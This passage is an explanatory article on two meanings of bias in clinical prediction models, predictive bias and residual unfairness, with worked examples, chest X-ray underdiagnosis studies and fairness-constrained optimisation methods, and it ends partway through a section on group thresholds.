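# Predictive bias and residual unfairness in clinical prediction models

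## Two meanings of bias in a clinical prediction model

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease now (a diagnostic model) or will develop one within a given time (a prognostic model). Researchers traditionally built these models with regression and increasingly use machine learning, which fits more flexible models to large sets of past cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each: a logistic regression that predicts the risk of a permanent stoma after surgery for obstructive colon cancer, and a deep-learning model that detects atrial fibrillation from an electrocardiogram with a normal rhythm. Doctors and health systems use the models' estimates to decide whom to test, treat or refer.

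Researchers use "bias" for two different faults in a clinical prediction model. The first is that the model predicts less well for one group of patients than for another. The second is that it disadvantages one group even though it predicts equally well for all of them, because it was built from records that reflect unequal access, diagnosis and care.

### From inputs to a decision

Suppose a health system runs a programme of nurse visits and regular phone calls for patients whose health is likely to get worse. It has fewer places than patients who could benefit, so it uses a score to choose among them. The developers fit a model to the records of past patients. The inputs are age, diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier visits, which the system already has on record. The recorded outcome, or label, is an emergency hospital stay in the following year. The model gives each patient a score between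 0 and 1, the estimated probability of such a stay. The developers then set a threshold, say 0.3, and the programme invites everyone at or above it.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 past patients had a hospital stay. The score flags 160 of those 200, so its true positive rate (also called sensitivity) is 80%. It also flags 80 of the 800 who had no hospital stay, so its false positive rate is 10%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

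Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed rates. Of 100 patients with a score of 0.2, about 20 should have a hospital stay; if 30 do, the score is too low. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures only how well the model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had a hospital stay has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect, and 0.8 means the model ranks 80% of such pairs correctly.

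A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Van Calster and colleagues evaluate ADNEX, a model for telling malignant from benign ovarian tumours, on data from 894 women. Its AUC was 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours (95%) and 164 of the 460 benign ones (36%). Using this threshold implies that doctors will accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, so that number of false alarms is tolerable. But the model's probabilities were too low, as there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

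The choice of measure matters just as much in comparisons between groups, so any claim of equal performance has to specify the measure used. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) imagine two groups, one in which 20% of patients have the outcome and one in which 30% do. A test has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Yet a patient flagged by the test has a 50% chance of the outcome in the first group and about a 63% chance in the second.

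### Where the two definitions come from

In the preprint *An AI-Guided Data Centric Strategy to Detect and Mitigate Biases in Healthcare*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2023) distinguish predictive bias from residual unfairness. They define predictive bias as "differences in performance against, or in favor of, a subpopulation". Their example is a model for reading chest X-rays that missed disease more often in patients who were Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Residual unfairness is unfairness that can remain after developers optimise a model on a fairness metric, if the underlying data set is biased. Their example of this is a score that predicted the cost of care instead of health. As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, as *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) summarises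 the finding.

The journal version, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, renames the pair "performance-affecting" and "performance-invariant" bias, though the old terms survive in its methods section. It also adds formulas. Let Q be a performance measure, Xa and Xb two groups of patients, Y the recorded outcome and Ŷ the prediction. Performance-affecting bias is present when

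|Q(Xa, Y, Ŷ) − Q(Xb, Y, Ŷ)| > 0.

Performance-invariant bias is present when Q is the same for both groups but the patients the model flags in one group come from a different distribution than those it flags in the other. For example, flagged Black patients may be sicker than flagged White patients.

Read literally, that last condition is too broad, because flagged men and flagged women will differ in many ways unrelated to need. The definition works only if the comparison is restricted to what the decision is about, which in a care programme is need. The new name also changes the meaning slightly. In the preprint, residual unfairness is what remains after an attempted correction, whereas performance-invariant bias requires only equal performance, whether or not anyone has attempted a correction.

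The phrase "residual unfairness" itself is older. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, gave it a narrower and more formal sense. Their standard case is a bank that knows who repaid a loan only among the applicants it approved, but that will apply its new model to every applicant. They write Z = 1 for people in the training data and T = 1 for people in the target population, meaning everyone to whom the model will apply. For two groups a and b, the inequity of opportunity is the difference in true positive rates:

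ε = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group b).

A developer who equalises true positive rates on the training data makes ε zero among people with Z = 1. Any nonzero ε among people with T = 1 is the residual unfairness, and Kallus and Zhou prove conditions under which it harms the group that past decisions had already disadvantaged. Their definition assumes that every recorded outcome is correct and that the only problem is which people have records, so it does not cover a score trained on cost instead of need.

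Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the underlying worry to educational testing in the 1960s, when T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if it produced consistent errors of prediction for members of a subgroup, a definition close to predictive bias. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of such bias. Thorndike, another testing researcher, soon objected that such discussions assumed the criterion, here the grades, to be "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they received. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this may mean only that the grades were more biased than the test.

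### Recorded outcomes and target outcomes

Thorndike's objection also applies to hospital records. The care programme exists for patients who need more care, so the target outcome is the need for care. The recorded outcome, a hospital stay, is only a stand-in for that need.

A model can be biased in one sense but not the other even when every record is correct. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) retells a case from the 1990s in which a team trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.86. A rule-based model trained on the same data learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often, most likely because doctors sent many of them straight to intensive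 care. But a doctor deciding on admission wants to know who would die if everyone received the same care, and the rule was dangerously wrong about that.

Tal also gives an example involving group membership. A biopsy is a reliable test for skin cancer, but doctors in the United States typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage, so early disease in Black patients may be under-represented in the data. Decision makers want to predict the diagnosis each patient would have received if diagnosis had been equally reliable for Black and White patients.

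With this distinction it is possible to say exactly where predictive bias and residual unfairness differ. Each can take the form of a gap between groups, and the true positive rate will serve for both:

- Gap on the record: the difference between groups in the share of patients flagged, among those in the available data who have the recorded outcome.
- Gap on the target: the same difference among those in the target population who have the target outcome.

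Predictive bias is a difference between patient groups in how well a model predicts the outcome recorded in the data. Residual unfairness is any difference that remains in how well it predicts the outcome it is meant to predict, once the difference on the recorded outcome is zero. Residual unfairness cannot always be measured.

Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a hospital stay on record. The score flags 160 of those 200 in each group, so the true positive rate is 80% in both. In group A, those 200 are the only patients who needed more care. In group B, another 100 patients needed more care but never reached a hospital, and the score flags only 20 of them because their files show few earlier visits. The score therefore flags 180 of the 300 patients in group B who needed more care, or 60%.

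Changing the numbers for group B gives the other combinations. Group A stays at 80% on both counts throughout.

| | No gap on the target | Gap on the target |
|---|---|---|
| **No gap on the record** | Neither fault. Record: A 80%, B 80%. Target: A 80%, B 80%. | Residual unfairness alone. Record: A 80%, B 80%. Target: A 80%, B 60%. |
| **Gap on the record** | Predictive bias alone. Record: A 80%, B 60%. Target: A 80%, B 80%. | Both. Record: A 80%, B 60%. Target: A 80%, B 45%. |

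The lower left cell arises if 50 of group B's 200 hospital stays reflected no real need, and the score flags 120 of the 150 patients who did need care and none of the 50 who did not. The score then seems to miss those 50, although they did not need care. Paulus and Kent describe this kind of over-recording in thyroid and breast cancer, whose recorded rates are too high in affluent communities, where doctors look harder for them.

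In the lower right cell, the score flags 120 of group B's 200 recorded hospital stays and 15 of the 100 patients whose need went unrecorded. If the developers lower the threshold for group B until the score flags 160 of those stays and 20 of those patients, the model moves to the upper right cell. It now performs equally for the two groups when measured against recorded stays, but a gap of 20 points remains when it is measured against need. The unfairness is strictly "residual" only once performance on the record is equal.

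The upper right cell is a problem because an ordinary performance test cannot distinguish it from the cell on its left. Gulamali and colleagues (2025) observe that in the cost case, models for three different recorded outcomes had similar predictive power, although two of the three were biased. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, point out more generally that a model that predicts biased data accurately will make systematic errors in the target population, and that nobody can detect these errors from the data without knowing how the bias arose. They also caution that where health differs between groups, even the best possible model will generally perform unequally, so a performance gap on the recorded outcome, as in the bottom row, does not by itself prove that a model is bad.

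Most available fairness metrics measure a model's performance against recorded outcomes. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found that 48 of the 63 metrics they collected do this. In their view, using such a metric is justified only if one accepts the recorded outcomes as a fair representation of the target population. The other 15 ignore outcomes and compare, for example, the share of each group that the model flags. These don't measure the gap on the target either, because even a perfect model would flag unequal shares if need were unequal.

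### Three ways the data can carry inequity

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) begins with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that fails too often on women, and solves the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other predicts job candidates' suitability from ratings people gave them, sees that women score low, and collects more women's records, but gets the same result. More data fixed the first model because it had lacked data on women, but could not fix the second because the ratings were a poor measure of qualification.

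Medical data may leave out patients because data on a condition exist only for those whom someone judged ill enough for further screening. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of under-representation representation bias. Recorded outcomes may also be wrong, which they call measurement bias. For instance, a painkiller prescription is a poor record of how much pain a patient was in. Historical bias can be present even when the data are complete and correct, if the conditions they describe are unjust. If group B lives in worse housing and further from a clinic, its members may really fall ill more often, and an accurate score will reflect that. Both gaps in the table can then be zero. The objection is to the conditions, or to what a decision based on the score does to people living in them, and comparing error rates will not reveal either problem.

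The distinction between a wrong outcome and an accurate record of injustice is not always clear. Paulus and Kent discuss models that predict death in intensive care, which doctors might use to judge whether further treatment is futile. Hospitals that give poorer care have more deaths, so a model trained across many hospitals may assign a higher risk to the kinds of patients they treat, and so encourage doctors to withdraw care from such patients earlier. If the target outcome is death, the records are accurate and the injustice lies in the care, but if the target is death under ideal care, which Paulus and Kent regard as the true outcome of interest, the records contain the wrong outcome. Statistics cannot determine which target is right, because that depends on what the decision is supposed to be about.

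### Conflicting uses of "bias" and "fairness"

The meaning of "bias" varies from one paper to the next in this literature. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, observe that researchers informally call data "biased" for almost any undesirable property, from past prejudice to missing values. Tal points out that doctors call a blood test biased when it is inaccurate, whereas machine-learning researchers accept that a model can be both highly accurate and deeply biased. Matos and colleagues left "bias" out of their search terms because it was too ambiguous.

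Formal definitions also conflict. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* calls a model fair if it performs similarly for different types of patients and if traits such as gender, age or ethnic origin do not distort its output or the results of using it. The absence of predictive bias satisfies only the first condition. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* defines fairness as the absence of bias at every stage, from data collection to use. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* reserves "bias" for group differences in accuracy or calibration and "fairness" for clinical decisions.

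Paulus and Kent also distinguish bias from fairness, but they do so differently from Gulamali and colleagues. They use "algorithmic bias" for faults in model design, data or sampling, including a mislabelled outcome, that may affect performance in a subgroup. They consider fairness a concern only when a decision is "polar", meaning that one end of the scale is always better for the patient, as with a score that rations donor organs. A prediction that helps a patient decide whether to take a statin is not polar, because the patient and clinician both want it to be accurate, so an unbiased model is enough. The care programme is polar because its places are scarce. If its score uses a poor proxy for need, Paulus and Kent would call that bias and look for a better label, while Gulamali and colleagues would call the result residual unfairness.

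## How a model comes to perform differently across groups

A model can predict less well for one group of patients than for another for several reasons. Its developers may have had data on too few patients from that group. The disease may present more variably in the group, so the model needs more examples to learn its signs. The inputs may carry less information about the group's members. Or the model may fit the majority at the expense of everyone else. These causes need different remedies, and the size of a performance gap is not enough to identify which of them produced it.

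### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap in a model's prediction error between two groups into three parts. The split is simplest for squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). If developers could draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and fit a model to each, the models would give somewhat different predictions for the same patient.

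- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because patients with identical inputs can have different outcomes.
- Bias is the squared distance between the models' average prediction and the best possible one. This is a statistical term, much narrower than "predictive bias".
- Variance is how widely the individual models' predictions scatter around their average.

Averaged over a group's patients, the three parts add up to the group's expected error. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is therefore

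Γ = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

A similar formula, with weights on the noise and the variance, holds for false positive and false negative rates.

Suppose the expected error is 0.12 in group A (noise 0.10, bias 0.01, variance 0.01) and 0.19 in group B (noise 0.13, bias 0.02, variance 0.04). Variance accounts for 0.03 of the 0.07 gap, and more patients from group B would reduce it. Bias accounts for 0.01, which a more flexible model could remove, though flexible models usually need more data to keep their variance down. The remaining 0.03 is noise, which only new input variables can reduce.

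Chen and colleagues also prove that if the noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected error in both unless it gets more information or predicts worse than the best possible model. They observe that most fairness constraints work by making predictions worse.

Noise is hard to measure directly when a model has many inputs, so one suggestion is to plot each group's error against the size of the training set. The error tends to follow a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of patients. The first term shrinks as n grows, while δ contains the noise and any bias that more data will not remove. If two groups have different values of δ, adding patients will not close the gap between them. On US census data, the difference between men and women in the false negative rate of an income model fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. According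 to the fitted curves, a difference of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

In one study, a model predicted death in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital, with an AUC of 0.81. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample, compared with 71% for White patients. Black and Hispanic patients died at nearly the same rate (10.9% and 10.3%), yet the model's error differed greatly between them. Some gaps narrowed with more training data, while others were concentrated in particular diseases. Among cancer patients, for example, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Developers can use this pattern to decide where to look for missing variables, but the smallest group had fewer than 600 patients in all, so the highest and lowest error rates within one disease are uncertain.

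More recent work describes the same limit. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) treats the irreducible error in the outcome as a floor that a larger sample cannot lower. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) cites a study of 227,087 heart-surgery patients in which the AUC was only about 0.83. Some much smaller data sets give higher AUCs, perhaps because the task is easier, the inputs are richer, or the testing overstated performance.

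### Avoidable and unavoidable underperformance

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) use this split in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* to distinguish two kinds of underperformance. In the first, the model does worse in a group than it could with unlimited data and ideal modelling. This kind is avoidable and corresponds to bias and variance. In the second, the model does as well as the inputs allow, but the task is harder in one group. This kind corresponds to noise and can't be avoided without changing the inputs.

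Prediction tasks can be harder in some groups for physical reasons. Breast tissue obscures part of the chest in a frontal X-ray, so the image shows women's lungs less clearly. Ultrasound images are also poorer in obese patients. Fluctuating hormone levels affect many diagnostic tasks in women, and a model without hormone measurements cannot account for them. Older patients more often have several diseases at once.

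Being a minority in the training data does not by itself make a model perform worse for a group. If the relation between inputs and outcome is the same for everyone, the model can learn it from majority patients and apply it to the minority. Petersen and colleagues found, in brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, that raising the share of women in a training set of fixed size slightly improved the results for both women and men. They suggest that this can happen when the relation is similar in both groups but noisier in one.

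When the relation between predictors and outcome differs between groups, a model can fit some groups worse than others. Standard training minimises the average error over all patients, so the largest group has the most influence. If group A has 900 patients and group B has 100, a change that lowers the average error by 0.01 in group A and raises it by 0.08 in group B still lowers the overall average. A flexible model could learn a separate rule for each group, but training is not guaranteed to find those rules.

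| Cause | Part of the error it raises | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few patients from the group | Variance | More patients from the group, or a simpler model |
| More variable presentation | Variance; also noise if the inputs miss the variation | More patients; also new inputs if the existing ones miss the variation |
| One rule that mainly fits the majority | Bias | A more flexible model, separate models, or inputs that explain the difference |
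| Less informative inputs | Noise | Better or additional measurements |

All of this assumes that the outcome labels are correct. Random errors in the labels can make the model's performance in a group look worse than it is, and systematic errors can hide a real difference between groups.

### Two early chest X-ray studies

Much of the debate goes back to two studies from 2020 and 2021. Both mainly used DenseNet-121, then a standard image-recognition network.

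In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied only the sex ratio of the training data. They used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 chest diseases. Women made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training data. The number of images stayed the same, and men and women contributed equal numbers of cases of each disease. The team repeated the experiment 20 times and measured the AUC separately in men and women.

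Models trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the minority sex, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Models trained on a balanced set performed about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex. The pattern also held for two other networks and for CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford.

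Because only the sex ratio changed, the experiment is good evidence that under-representation can cause a gap. It is also evidence that increasing representation cannot close every gap. Petersen and colleagues point out that models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They found no disease with a clear gap in the other direction.

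Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied which patients a model wrongly labels as healthy. They trained models on the NIH images, on CheXpert, on 371,858 images from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), and on all three datasets combined (707,626 images). They measured the false positive rate of the label "no finding", which is the share of patients with a recorded disease to whom the model assigns that label, and used the same threshold for all patients.

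In the Boston data, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the NIH data, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though the over-80 group was very small. The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this to mean that the models were selectively classifying patients in these groups as healthy, since random error would have raised both rates. They also acknowledged that the labels came from clinical records and might already reflect underdiagnosis by doctors.

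Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) start from that concession in their reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each data set at random, so the test labels had the same faults as the training labels. Suppose doctors overlooked disease in 20 of 100 sick patients in group B and recorded "no finding" for them. A model that has learned to repeat this mistake appears fair because it agrees with the labels, while a model that correctly detects disease in those 20 patients appears to make more errors in group B. The measured gap is reliable only if the test labels are mostly right, but then the training labels are mostly right too, and the models cannot have learned underdiagnosis from them.

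In this example the correct model's apparent errors count as overdiagnosis, whereas the 2021 study found underdiagnosis in the groups it was concerned about. The reply also makes an argument that fits this finding better: groups differ in age and in how common disease is, and with a single threshold these differences shift the true and false positive rates together. In CheXpert, 7 to 9% of women over 40 had the label "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14 to 21% of women under 40. A model that has learned this difference will call younger women healthy more often, both correctly and incorrectly.

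The labels were also unreliable in general. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and its F1 score for "no finding", measured against radiologists' own annotations, was as low as 0.76 (1 is perfect). Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the study's design could not separate a fault in the model from a fault in the data. They do not conclude that the models were fair.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

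Underdiagnosis gaps persist in newer models. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), underdiagnosis rates in the Boston data differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. More data can narrow such gaps. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that training first on synthetic X-rays reduced the largest underdiagnosis gap between groups by 19% on average, while the AUC rose. For groups defined by sex and race in the Boston data, the gap fell from 26 to 21 percentage points.

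If the scores in group B are all somewhat higher than those in group A, the model may rank patients equally well within each group, but more of group B, sick and healthy alike, will cross a shared threshold. The two groups will then have the same AUC but different error rates. The most direct test of this threshold explanation is *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, by Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026). They examined 117 chest X-ray models, built from nine image encoders (networks that turn an image into numbers) and covering 13 findings. They tested each hospital separately, because a difference between groups in pooled data may really be a difference between hospitals.

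Within the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC. The false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6. The result was the same for 299 further models, including some whose encoders were trained on racially balanced data. Balancing the data therefore does not remove this kind of gap, but changing the threshold might. However, a high AUC in every group means only that the model ranks patients well against the recorded labels.

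Recent evidence on performance differences by sex is inconsistent. *CLARiTy* (2025) reports a difference in AUC of at most 0.003 between men and women in the NIH data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance for men in three data sets, while *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that two models did about 2% better for women. All three papers found poorer results in the youngest patients.

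A performance gap between groups may also reflect how their images were taken. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model on 223,228 X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. Its true positive rate was 60% for Black patients and 43% for White patients, but the AUCs were nearly identical (0.86 and 0.85), which again suggests a threshold effect. The rate varied about as much with the direction of the X-ray beam. It was 59% for images taken from back to front and 46% for those taken from front to back, a view that magnifies the heart. If one group is X-rayed from front to back more often, the model's results for that group will be worse for that reason.

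Bissoto and colleagues then used an algorithm to sort the test images into 15 clusters. True positive rates ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, a far wider spread than between demographic groups. However, part of this spread results from the method, because the algorithm used the model's predictions to sort the images. One cluster contained mostly images that the model had classified as positive, so it had few missed cases and many false alarms.

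Label errors remain the hardest explanation to rule out. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compares how often radiologists disagreed about CheXpert images, finds similar rates across groups, and concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of the performance gaps. The similar rates are some evidence against random errors but weaker evidence against systematic ones, since radiologists who all overlook the same disease in the same group will agree with each other.

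### Why even the best possible model performs unequally

Pfohl and colleagues show that a model's performance will generally differ between groups if the groups differ in risk or in how their disease presents, even when the labels are correct, the sample is large and representative, and the model gives every patient the best estimate that the inputs allow. They describe several ways groups can differ, the simplest being covariate shift and label shift.

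Under covariate shift, the inputs are distributed differently across groups, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk regardless of group. Suppose the inputs in the care programme divide patients into two types, one with a 10% risk of a hospital stay and the other with a 40% risk. The model predicts these risks exactly, and the programme invites everyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more. Group B has more high-risk patients.

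| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% risk | 800 | 500 |
| Patients with a 40% risk | 200 | 500 |
| Hospital stays | 160 | 250 |
| Hospital stays flagged | 80 | 200 |
| True positive rate | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 40% |

The true positive rates differ by 30 points even though the model makes no avoidable errors. In group A, half of all hospital stays occur among low-risk patients, and no model with these inputs could identify which of those patients will be hospitalized.

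In label shift, the reverse case, the outcome is more common in one group, but patients who have it look the same in both groups, and so do patients who don't. A model that ignores group membership will then have equal error rates. Paulus and Kent's hypothetical test, for example, caught 80% of cases in both groups, but a positive result meant a 50% risk in one and 63% in the other. If a model takes group membership into account and gives each patient the correct risk, the error rates differ. With this test and a threshold of 55%, such a model would flag nobody in the first group and still catch 80% of cases in the second.

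In other cases, the same inputs imply different risks in different groups, or the disease is equally common in each group but looks different. Adding group membership to the inputs then generally improves the predictions, but Pfohl and colleagues show that it does not make performance equal across groups.

They propose weighted evaluation to find out whether a known difference between groups explains a gap. The evaluator chooses a variable V, such as the inputs, and gives each patient in the whole population a weight proportional to P(group a | V), the probability that someone with that value of V belongs to group a. The weighted population then has the same distribution of V as group a. The last step is to subtract the model's performance in the weighted population from its performance in group a:

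T = performance in group a − performance in the weighted population.

In the example, the two groups together have 1,300 low-risk and 700 high-risk patients, and the overall true positive rate is 68%, compared with 80% in group B. Group B contains 500 of the low-risk patients and 500 of the high-risk ones. Weighting all low-risk patients by 500/1,300 and all high-risk patients by 500/700 gives a population with 500 of each type and a true positive rate of 80%. So T is zero, and the mix of patients explains the whole gap.

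The choice of V determines what the test examines. Weighting on the inputs tests whether patients with the same inputs have similar outcomes in every group. Weighting on the outcome can reveal label shift, provided the model does not use group membership. Weighting on the score tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group. When Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, differences in the inputs explained much of the racial gap in how well models predicted income, but generally not the gap in how well they predicted who had public health insurance.

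T can be zero even when the model is bad. If the model in the example flagged only the low-risk patients, it would fail equally badly for patients of the same type in both groups, so T would still be zero. Weighting also cannot correct wrong labels or a sample that misrepresents the target population, unless the evaluator knows how the distortion arose.

### Interpreting an observed gap

Lotfinia and colleagues note that some difference between the best and worst groups will appear by chance even if the model performs equally well for all groups. The first step is therefore to check that the gap is larger than chance would produce. If it is, and the labels are sound, the model's errors fall more heavily on some patients, which may harm them whatever the cause. But the gap alone does not establish that the model could be improved, that the worst group had too few patients in the training data,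 or that equalising the error rates would help anyone.

In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested common risk scores on 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. The scores missed a larger share of readmissions among White and higher-income patients, and raised more false alarms for Black and low-income patients. At face value, the scores would more often lead hospitals to overlook White patients who need help and to help Black patients who do not need it.

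But Black patients also had more readmissions (12.8% against 11.1% in Maryland), and a group at higher risk tends to have fewer missed cases and more false alarms even under an ideal model. Wang and colleagues add that the error rates may reflect gaps in care. If the model predicts a readmission and the patient needs to return to hospital but cannot get there, the prediction counts as a false alarm.

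## What fairness-constrained optimisation changes and what it takes as given

Developers who find a performance gap between groups can use fairness-constrained optimisation, which trains or adjusts a model to predict well while keeping a chosen difference between groups small. This can reduce predictive bias, often with some loss of accuracy. But the method measures both accuracy and fairness against recorded outcomes, so any flaws in those outcomes carry over into the model.

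### The formula

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make a model's average error as small as possible. The fairness version adds a second term. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, write it in this form:

min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)) + λR

- N is the number of patients in the training data, xᵢ is the inputs for patient i, and yᵢ is that patient's recorded outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not).
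- f(xᵢ; θ) is the predicted probability. θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, such as regression coefficients.
- ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the recorded outcome. Squared error is one example.
- R is the gap between groups on the chosen measure. It is zero when the groups are equal and positive otherwise.
- λ is a number, zero or larger, that sets how much the gap counts relative to the loss.

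For equal opportunity, R could be the difference in true positive rates. That difference is awkward to minimise because it jumps as patients' scores cross the threshold, so developers often use a smoother substitute. One is the squared difference between the average score of a group's patients who had the outcome and the average score of all patients who had it.

Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.20 and a gap of 0.20, and another has an average loss of 0.23 and a gap of 0.05. Each model's total is its average loss plus λ times its gap. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.22 and 0.235, so the first model is preferred. With λ at 0.5, they are 0.30 and 0.255, so the second has the lower total. The developers have to choose λ according to how much accuracy they will give up for a smaller gap, because no correct value can be derived mathematically.

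Some methods limit the gap instead of weighting it. They minimise the loss while keeping the gap below a tolerance ε, say two percentage points. The software often does this by adjusting a weight like λ until the gap is small enough.

### Before, during and after training

Developers can intervene at three stages. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) tests one method for each.

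Before training, developers can reweight the data. The method in this study, called reweighing, gives every patient in group a with outcome y the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y).

Each patient's weight is the share of patients who would have the same group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 in group A and 300 in group B have the outcome. In group A, the weights are 1.25 for patients with the outcome and 0.94 for those without it. In group B, they are 0.83 and 1.07. After weighting, each group counts as having 250 patients with the outcome and 750 without. Training then proceeds as usual. If group B really is at higher risk, however, the weights remove that difference from the training data, and a model that can tell the groups apart will learn to understate group B's risk.

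During training, developers can add the penalty λR or set a limit on the gap. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues used exponentiated gradient reduction, which trains a model, measures the gaps, changes how much each patient counts in training to shrink the gaps, and trains again. Each final prediction comes from a model chosen at random from these rounds, so two patients with identical records can receive different predictions.

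After training, developers can leave the model unchanged and choose a separate threshold for each group. This is often the only option for a hospital that has bought a model it cannot retrain. Staff must then know each patient's group when they apply the score, and two patients with the same score may be treated differently. Paulus and Kent describe such constraints as formalised affirmative action and contrast them with an approach that tries to keep race, and any input that serves only as a proxy for it, out of the model.

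Deleting group membership from the inputs rarely closes a gap between groups, because other inputs can reveal a patient's group. In the opioid-treatment data that Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues studied, removing race, ethnicity and other sensitive attributes left overall performance almost unchanged, but the gaps remained.

### Choosing thresholds for two groups

The standard method for setting group thresholds comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). It needs only each patient's score, group and outcome. In this example, based on the care programme from the first section, groups A and B again each have 1,000 patients, including 200 who had a hospital stay, but the score is now better at ranking patients in group A.

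| Group and threshold | Hospital stays flagged | True positive rate | Other patients flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.4 | 150 of 200 | 75% | 60 of 800 | 7.5% |
| A, 0.3 | 160 of 200 | 80% | 80 of 800 | 10% |
| B, 0.3 | 120 of 200 | 60% | 80 of 800 | 10% |
| B, 0.2 | 160 of 200 | 80% | 208 of 800 | 26% |

With a shared threshold of 0.3, the true positive rate is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. Equal opportunity requires only that these two rates match, so the developers can satisfy it by lowering group B's threshold to 0.2. The programme then invites 40 more group B patients who would have had a hospital stay and 128 more who would not.

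Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, which are now 10% in group A and 26% in group B. The developers cannot lower group B's rate to 10% without missing more hospital stays, because the score does not separate group B's patients well enough. If they want to keep the true positive rate at 80%, they have to raise group A's false positive rate to 26%. They cannot do this with a single threshold for group A, because lowering it would also raise the group's true positive rate above 80%.

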